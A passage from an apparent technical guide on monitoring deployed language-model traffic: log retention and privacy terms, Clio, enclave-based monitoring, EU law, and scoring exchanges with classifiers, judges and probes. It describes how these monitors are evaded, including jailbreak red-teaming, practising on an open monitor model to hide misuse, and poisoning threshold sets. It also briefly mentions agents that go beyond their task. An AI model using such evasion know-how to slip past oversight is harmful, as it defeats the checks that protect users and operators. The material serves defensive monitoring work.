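A metadata-only log leaves out the text, as OpenTelemetry's conventions do by default, but keeps the other fields and can include the result of an automatic check. Such a log could show that an account set off a cyberattack classifier on 12 of the last 30 days, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether the account belonged to a criminal or a security firm. The operator also can't apply a new classifier to old exchanges. If researchers discover a new jailbreak in June, a metadata-only log won't show who was using it in May. Metadata can also be sensitive, for example when it shows that an employee sent 40 messages to the company's counselling chatbot at night.

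Keeping the text for only a short time limits how much a thief or a court can obtain at once, but it also makes slow attacks harder to spot. If an attacker sends one suspicious request every ten days, a 30-day log will usually contain three of them, while a 7-day log will never contain more than one. An operator can reduce this problem by deleting the text after a month and keeping the risk scores for longer. The scores would still show a slow pattern, although nobody could read the exchanges behind it.

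Restricted access leaves the text in place and controls who can open it, as Microsoft does with locked-down workstations and case-by-case approvals. The operator should also record each time an employee opens an exchange, with the case number and reason, and have someone outside the review team check those records. The reviewers in the running example read 200 exchanges a day, so an employee who opened 5,000 would stand out. These controls work against curious or dishonest staff, but they wouldn't have protected DeepSeek's database, which anyone could query directly. Encryption protects stolen files unless the thief also gets the key.

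### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. OpenAI offers approved API customers this option and a weaker one called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep customers' text out of the logs OpenAI uses to look for abuse. Zero data retention also stops the main API functions from saving responses for the customer's later use.

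OpenAI can still keep some data under its "zero data retention" option. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. Some functions, such as stored conversation threads, keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI may also hold an encrypted form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to answer follow-up requests faster.

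OpenAI can also withdraw either option for particular models after notifying the customer in writing, and replace it with Private Retention or Safety Retention. Under Private Retention, it stores the text in encrypted logs that people read only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

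With zero retention, a check can examine only the current exchange. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for these customers work this way, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The post previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without showing OpenAI the text. Axios reported that the data can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Its staff would presumably have to ask the customer what caused a signal, which is a problem if the customer is the one misusing the model.

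Anthropic initially took the opposite course with its most capable models, requiring business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention. It called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected the rule to be unpopular and said it could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic has since softened the rule. Under a planned programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, companies with zero-retention terms will keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Until the programme starts, eligible companies can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, without Anthropic retaining anything. Both companies have therefore moved towards having customers hold the logs.

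### Retention and review terms compared

Consumer terms differ from business terms. The API terms in the table are OpenAI's own. The consumer terms come from *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, a Tom's Guide article that compiled them from the companies' help pages.

| Service | How long the company keeps the text | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days in abuse logs by default, longer if the law or safety requires it | zero data retention rules it out, apart from the exceptions above |
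| ChatGPT, consumer | until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats about 30 days | possible, including for temporary chats when checking for abuse |
| Gemini, consumer | up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed; up to 72 hours for new chats if the user turns activity history off | possible in both cases; Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers |
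| Claude, consumer | about 30 days for incognito chats | possible; Anthropic removes account details from chats it uses to improve models |

The longest period in the table applies to chats that human reviewers have read. Deleting a Gemini conversation doesn't delete the reviewed copy, and users generally can't tell whether one exists. Disconnecting a chat from an account leaves its contents intact, so a description of a rare illness and a small workplace may still identify the writer.

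All the companies in the table treat model training separately from storage and review, and they reserve the right to process chats for safety whatever the training setting. Users who opt out of training often assume that they have opted out of storage and review as well.

### Clio: finding patterns without reading conversations

An operator that keeps its logs can still reduce how much of them people read. Anthropic's Clio was an early published system for this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the following steps:

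1. A model answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
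4. The system drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.
5. A model arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts browse on a map or as a tree.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so analysing a day's traffic in the running example would cost about $490.

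Clio has exposed coordinated misuse. In one cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Clio also helped find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for clusters where its ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had often flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had missed translations of sexually explicit text.

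Anthropic gives up much of Clio's privacy protection when it uses Clio for safety. It skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small group of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. In that role, Clio helps people decide which conversations to read. Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it is poor at finding a single extreme request. If the 100 harmful exchanges in the running example had nothing in common, Clio would probably miss them all.

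Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw only categories and percentages, which protected users but made errors hard to catch, because nobody could read the conversations to check whether the categories fit. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

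### What Clio can still leak

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to privacy researchers at Imperial College London. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers could not identify any user in the two weeks they had. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's summary contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

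The Imperial team worked only from published results. Annamalai and colleagues tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations in the traffic so that Clio groups them with a particular person's chat and reveals what that chat says. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

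The result depended heavily on the models inside Clio. With Qwen models, the attacker could name a disease for 65% of the targets and was wrong only once. With Claude models, the attacker could do so for 17% and made no mistakes. In a related test, the attacker knew five symptoms and could extract the disease from 163 summaries across the four model families. Clio's final privacy check rejected none of these summaries and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating.

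The attack became much less effective as traffic grew. In tests on Claude models with five known symptoms, the attacker learned the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. There were only 100 targets, so that 2% was two people. The rate on Anthropic's real traffic could be lower still, but a leak could still harm the person whose diagnosis it revealed.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards, samples conversations at random from a very large volume, and has staff check the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that some groups already create fake accounts on a large scale. Anthropic's defence seems reasonable for three closely supervised studies. It would weaken if the company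 opened the system to many researchers, because more people would know when and how to plant conversations.

Differential privacy gives firmer protection by adding random noise so that no single record can change the published result by much. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked URANIA, a system of this kind, with Claude models and fairly weak noise settings, the attacker answered correctly only 48% to 65% of the time, compared with 100% on Clio. The noise also makes the summaries less useful, for example by causing them to omit topics. Safety work aims to find particular accounts, which differential privacy would hide.

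### Verifiably scoped monitoring

Customers who let a provider monitor their traffic have to trust the provider's description of what it looks for. A model that searches for requests about weapons could search for political opinions just as easily if someone changed its instructions, and the customer wouldn't know. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes replacing that trust with a technical check.

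The provider and the customer first sign a plan that lists the permitted questions and the form of the answers. An openly available model then runs inside a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The enclave's hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running, so the customer can check that it is the agreed program. The provider stores the conversations encrypted, and only the enclave has the key.

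To check the traffic, the provider sends a question to the enclave. The program rejects questions outside the plan. For permitted ones, it decrypts the conversations, has the model read them, and releases only the agreed answer, which could be as little as a yes or no. Both sides must sign again to change the scope. Because the enclave can examine weeks of stored conversations together, it could in principle catch Houze's attacker, which a check on single exchanges can't do.

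This is near-zero rather than zero retention, because encrypted logs exist and a flaw in the enclave could expose them. Meta built WhatsApp's private AI features on similar hardware. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before launch found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. Many arose from data that the hardware's signed statement didn't cover or that the software failed to check. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), Gloria Z considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind such hardware are acceptable for monitoring AI.

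The model is another weak point because anyone can download it. A dishonest customer can practise on a private copy until they find wording that hides misuse, then use it in real conversations. Choosing at random among several models would make this harder. False alarms are also difficult to resolve when the provider can't read the text, so the customer needs a way to submit further evidence inside the enclave. A public demonstration runs the whole process on real hardware, but it lets anyone sign in as either party and isn't fit for private data.

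The permitted answers can leak information too. A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a provider could learn a great deal by asking thousands of narrow questions. The plan therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as their subject.

### Logging and privacy law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs from high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, education and credit decisions, and some built into regulated products, but not most shopping assistants. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events needed to monitor it in use.

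Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model and sells it, the firm is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is the deployer.

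These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and it limits what personal data a company may keep and for how long. Under Article 5, the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is processed for, and a company may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. A company therefore can't justify storing all conversations indefinitely by saying they might be useful one day. The GDPR still applies to a log in which names have been replaced with codes, as long as someone can reverse the process.

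The two laws conflict less than they first appear to. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 also refers to events and doesn't expressly require complete prompts and responses. A company could arguably keep an event record for six months and delete most of the text after 30 days. If the text is the only evidence of why a recruitment tool rejected an applicant, deleting it would be risky, so the company would need to keep at least the text behind the tool's decisions.

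The duty to keep logs still applies when the model's provider retains no data. An employer whose recruitment tool runs on such a model, for example, has to keep the logs under its own control, and the tool's logging proxy may be the only place they exist.

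## Scoring single exchanges for risk

Reviewers have to choose which stored exchanges to read. In the running example, if they picked 200 of each day's 1,000,000 exchanges at random, they would find a harmful one about once every 50 days. A risk score lets them start with the exchanges most likely to be harmful. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the scorer flags harmless exchanges.

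### Why the false-positive rate matters most

Suppose a scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes 10,089 flags a day, of which 0.9% are correct. In general,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate.

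| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | All flags | Precision | Harmful exchanges found by reading up to 200 flags at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% | about 2 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,090 | 8.3% | about 17 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 190 | 47% | 90 |

In the first row, reviewers would need 50 days to read one day's flags. In the last row, they would finish the same day. Better recall makes little difference by comparison. A scorer that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%. At 90% recall, the flags fit the review budget only if the scorer flags at most 110 harmless exchanges a day, or about 1 in 9,000.

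An operator can also raise precision by checking only the traffic where harm is more common. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges are among the 20,000 that call a payment tool. A scorer with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, applied only to those 20,000, would produce about 245 flags, 18% of them correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this approach for detecting fraud, with checks at high-value decision points. It also recommends calculating precision for a range of base rates, because operators rarely know their own.

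### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks whether an exchange contains a text pattern, such as a banned word or a known web address. Rules take almost no computing power to run, and the operator can explain every flag. But they match text regardless of its meaning. A rule against the word "kill" flags a programmer who asks how to kill a stuck process and misses a threat in polite language.

*StepShield* (2026) compared how well rules and a language model detected agents that had gone beyond their task. The rules caught 86% of the bad cases but flagged 78% of the good ones. The model caught 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the good ones. Bad cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so 9% of the cases the rules flagged were bad, compared with 60% of those the model flagged.

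The paper treats 8.1% as a realistic base rate, but that is 810 times the rate in the running example. In that example, the same model would produce about 56,000 flags a day, of which 0.17% would be correct. The test also covers only one set of broad rules, so it provides little evidence about narrow ones, such as a rule for detecting one particular malicious web address.

### Trained classifiers

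A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give a text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Many are small language models trained further for this task. They can recognise wordings that no rule lists, and scoring an exchange takes one run of a small model. Their errors often come from gaps in the examples. If most of the training texts about poisons are harmful, the classifier may flag a toxicology student's question.

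Harmful traffic is rare and sensitive, so developers often generate examples artificially. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that produces training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the "constitution". The developers added large amounts of harmless text to keep false positives down. One classifier checked prompts and another checked answers.

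That system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the system's successor. In the running example, that rate would mean 3,800 refused exchanges a day.

Checking prompts and answers separately also loses context. "Heat it gently for an hour" is harmless after a question about custard but not after one about a nerve agent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt and updates the score as the answer grows. It needed about 50% more compute, partly because it used a larger model to check answers.

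### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that applies written instructions to an exchange. CrabTrap's model does this with web requests. The operator can change the policy by editing the instructions, without collecting new training data. A capable judge can also interpret a long conversation or an unusual request better than a small classifier can.

The main drawback of using a model as a judge is cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of each exchange. Their work at Google DeepMind concerns prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from prompts about ordinary security work.

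A judge that answers only yes or no also has no threshold to adjust. The operator can rewrite the instructions instead, but this may only trade one kind of error for the other. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their original instructions on three Gemini models, and none reduced both false positives and missed attacks. Operators can estimate a judge's errors, and correct for them, by having people label a sample of its verdicts.

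### Probes inside the model

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

where **x** is the list of activations for one token, **w** is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant (here not the base rate), and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

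A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because providers don't normally send activations to customers. A deployer's logging proxy receives only text. A deployer can use a probe if it runs a model with published weights on its own machines.

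A probe scores each token, and the operator needs to combine these into one score for the whole text. Averaging works for short prompts, but one harmful sentence in a prompt of a million tokens barely changes the average. Taking the highest score avoids that problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of a stray high score. In the Google DeepMind tests, one probe that relied on the highest scores flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers selected a design that computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest of these averages.

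The table gives the error rates, in per cent, of two judges and two probes. The first two columns of figures give the rates of false positives, and the other three give the rates of missed attacks.

| Scorer | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
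| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 |
| Linear probe, simple average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the judges overall at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, but it did worse on attacks that develop over several turns. These figures come from test sets, although some of the harmless prompts came from user traffic with personal details removed. The researchers scored only prompts, not answers. Google has used the findings to put probes into its live Gemini service, but the paper gives no error rates for that service.

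Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 0.2%, would produce about 2,000 false flags a day in the running example. The rates for harmless security questions are much higher because experts chose questions that resemble attacks. Those rates are higher than a shopping assistant would have, but they may be more relevant for a company whose customers are security professionals.

### Cascades and their cost

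In a cascade, a cheap scorer checks every exchange and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive scorer. The average cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ that of the second, and *e* the share of exchanges that reach the second stage.

If a good classifier costs $0.001 per exchange, scoring all the traffic in the running example costs $1,000 a day. Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade whose first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With the good classifier as the second stage, the first stage would cost $333 a day and the second $100, for a total of $433. The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share the researchers report, so further savings had to come mainly from the first stage.

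Their final system uses a probe there. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the daily cost would fall to about $55 plus a tiny amount for the probe.

A cascade can lose recall because harmful exchanges that the first stage misses never reach the second. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, together they catch about 90%. Operators therefore set the first threshold low. A false positive at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal or add to reviewers' work.

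Anthropic's cascade sends every exchange that scores above the first threshold to a second stage. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). Averaging improved accuracy in tests, probably because the two make different mistakes. In one experiment, probe and classifier scores agreed less closely than the scores of two classifiers did.

Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score for each prompt. It treats prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and prompts above the upper one as attacks, and sends only those in between to a judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, and the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The judge also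 cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it never sees those prompts.

### Constitutional Classifiers++ on live traffic

Anthropic has, unusually, published results from real traffic. The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in "shadow" mode, which normally means scoring live exchanges without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05% of those exchanges.

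To test recall, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using a scoring guide, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

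| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

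The reduction in compute is large and fairly certain. Most of the drop in refusals, however, came from something other than the cascade and the probe. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but its newer version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it.

The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is far better than the test results in the previous table, although the two projects looked for different kinds of harm. In the running example, it would still mean up to 500 flags a day, two and a half times the review budget. The researchers don't report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful, so precision on live traffic is unknown.

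Recall on live traffic is also unknown, and the red-team results are imprecise. The final system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, against 0.019 for the older design, but the lower rate is based on a single vulnerability. The final system's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, above the older design's measured rate. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

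No red-teamer in the programme found a way to get all eight answers from the final system at half the detail of an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find such universal attacks on the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. Operators have to repeat these tests because people adapt to filters over time. The tests also have to cover the complete service, because Cunningham and colleagues found that ordinary software bugs around the classifiers could let harmful answers through.

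The results concern weapons that could cause mass casualties. An operator that also wants to detect fraud, harassment and child abuse material needs additional classifiers, and their false positives add up. At one million exchanges a day, ten classifiers that each flag a different 0.05% of traffic would produce 5,000 flags a day.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to base it on how many exchanges reviewers can read. If they can read 200 a day, the operator scores a typical day's traffic and uses the 200th-highest score as the threshold. This needs no labels, but the drawback is lower recall. If the day has 100 harmful exchanges and 60 of them are in the top 200, precision is 30% and reviewers never see the other 40. With a fixed threshold, the number of flags also varies from day to day. Reading the top 200 every day keeps the workload constant, but it misses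 more on a day with an unusual amount of abuse.

Another method is to decide how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. In the running example, one missed attack still counts as much as about 1,000 false flags, because one percentage point of false positives is about 10,000 exchanges and ten percentage points of missed harm is 10 exchanges.

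An earlier version of the project gave missed attacks one-fifth of that weight. The design selected under that weighting wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. The right weight depends on how much harm an operator thinks a missed attack would do and how many innocent users it is prepared to inconvenience.

A third method gives a statistical guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a monitor that scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the estimated probability that it is safe falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator collects *n* harmless examples and chooses the most sensitive setting for which

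(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where *k* is the number of those examples that would trigger an alarm and ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, the monitor may flag up to 49 of them. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of examples. A stricter version limits the chance of an unlucky set but usually needs more data.

Very low limits also require a lot of data. To guarantee the rate that fits the review budget in the running example, about 0.011%, the operator would need at least 9,090 harmless examples with none flagged by the monitor. Checking that many by hand would take the reviewers about 45 days. Schirmer and colleagues compared different scores at limits from 5% to 50%, so their results don't show how well the method works at the much lower rates that human review requires.

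All the results come from test sets: mathematical problems, conversations with red-teamers, and artificial harmful requests. The simple threshold raised alarms earlier than a more complicated statistical method, which sometimes caught more. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. The monitor caught nearly all harmful answers when it used a classifier trained for the dataset, but fewer than 80% when it used the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard on the red-team conversations.

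The researchers also tried scoring answers by the model's own confidence in each word it wrote, which requires no separate model. On math problems, with a false-positive limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong answers, while a separate checking model caught more than 90%.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability. Of all the exchanges with a score of 0.9, 90% should be harmful. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

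ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *N*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|

where *nₘ* is the number of predictions in group *m* and *N* is the total. If a classifier is 95% confident in each of 1,000 predictions and 700 are correct, its calibration error is 25 percentage points.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine openly available classifiers on 12 test sets. Most of the models were overconfident. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the classifier WildGuard reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. This shows that a classifier can sort cases well and still give misleading probabilities. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

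Poor calibration doesn't matter if reviewers use only the order of the scores. Suppose three exchanges have scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, while the true probabilities of harm are 30%, 5% and 1%. The scores are far too high, but the order is right, so reviewers who start at the top will read the same exchanges as they would if they had the true probabilities. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the AUROC the same.

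Calibration matters when the operator compares scores from different classifiers, combines scores across an account, or estimates how many unread exchanges are harmful. One way to improve it is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The operator fits the constant to labelled examples, and the scaling doesn't change how the exchanges rank.

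A classifier that is well calibrated on a test set can also be badly calibrated in use, because the base rates differ. Suppose half the examples in a test set are harmful and a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. That score is then nine times as common among harmful examples as among harmless ones. The running example has 9,999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so the odds that an exchange with this score is harmful are 9 to 9,999. A reviewer would therefore find that about 0.09% of these exchanges are harmful, rather than 90%.

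### What happens when traffic or the model changes

A change in the amount of abuse alters precision even if the scorer stays the same. If harmful exchanges in the running example fell from 100 a day to 20, a scorer with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would still produce about 1,000 flags, but its precision would drop from 8.3% to 1.8%. Reviewers might conclude that the scorer had broken. *Evaluating Deception* points out that a ranking measure such as AUROC would not change.

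Error rates can change when a service gets new kinds of users or prompts. If security professionals came to make up 10% of a service's traffic, and their questions resembled the difficult ones in the Google DeepMind tests, the selected probe's false-positive rate would nearly double, from 0.7% to about 1.3%. The linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, so a provider that used it and then began allowing very long prompts would have missed almost all attacks in them.

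In Anthropic's tests, a threshold chosen on public data gave only a rough idea of the workload on production traffic. The researchers set both the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the public chats in WildChat. On production traffic, both refused less than that, the first 0.073% and the second 0.038%. The guarantee in Schirmer and colleagues' method also holds only while the live traffic has the same mix as the examples.

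Updating the monitored model can change a probe's error rate even if users behave as before, because the model's activations change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the models but kept the probes and thresholds fixed. Across 18 comparisons with public models, the false-positive rate started at about 1%. It at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would raise false flags in the running example from about 10,000 a day to 151,000.

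AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons, so an operator who checked only that measure would have concluded that the probe was fine. The update had shifted most scores up or down together, so harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones but the old threshold was in the wrong place.

The operator can correct the false-positive rate without new labels by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them again with the new model and moving the threshold until it flags 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

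However, the stored prompts have to be clean. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An operator should therefore restrict who can edit the set and check after each update that the probe still catches a few known harmful examples.

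## Trust scores for answers and for accounts

The scorers described so far estimate whether a single exchange is harmful. There are also two kinds of trust score, one for whether an answer is likely to be correct and one for whether an account's user is likely to be honest. The two aren't interchangeable, so a shop may want the first to help it judge whether its chatbot gave the right delivery date and the second to help it judge whether a customer is using the chatbot to write phishing emails.

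### A trust score for classifiers

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a trust score for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. Most classifiers report their own confidence, but higher confidence doesn't always mean a higher chance of being right. The trust score instead compares a new item with examples whose classes people already know.

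The software first drops the most isolated examples in each class, which may be oddities. It then computes

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into "delivery", "refund" and "complaint", and labels a new message "delivery". If the nearest delivery example is at a distance of 2, the nearest refund at 6 and the nearest complaint at 9, the trust score is 6/2 = 3. If the nearest delivery example were at 5 and the nearest refund at 2, the score would be 2/5 = 0.4. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, so the label may be wrong.

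Jiang and colleagues suggest sending low-scoring cases to a human operator. In their tests, the score identified correct labels better than the classifier's own confidence did when each item was represented by a small or moderate number of values. It worked less well for items represented by very many values, as text usually is, and the result depended on how the researchers converted items into values. They also prove that when the score is high, the classifier is likely to agree with the best possible classifier, though even that one gets ambiguous cases wrong.

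The method needs a fixed list of classes, so an operator could use it to check a moderation classifier's labels but couldn't apply it directly to a chatbot's free-form answers.

### Scores built from agreement and self-assessment

A chatbot can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward a model for guessing rather than admitting doubt, much as an exam favours a student who guesses over one who leaves a blank. Cleanlab, which sells trust scores for answers, gives the example of a model that adds 57,834,849 and 38,833,747 and replies 96,668,696. The correct sum is 96,668,596, and nothing in the reply signals the error.

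One way to detect such errors is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. "It arrives on Friday" and "Expect your parcel on Friday" use different words but agree in meaning. *Semantic entropy*, a measure explained in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), deals with this by grouping answers that imply each other. It then computes

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

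where *p* is the probability of each group, which in the simplest version is its share of the answers. If all ten answers say Friday, the entropy is 0. If seven say Friday and three say Monday, it is 0.61, which means that the model is less certain.

Another way is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Cleanlab's method, published in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (2023) under the name BSDetector, combines the two:

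*C* = β*O* + (1 − β)*S*

Here *O* measures how well the answer agrees with the other answers, *S* is the model's rating of its own answer, and β sets the weight of each. If *O* is 0.4, *S* is 0.9 and β is 0.7, the score is 0.55. The model rated its answer highly, but the disagreement among its answers lowers the score.

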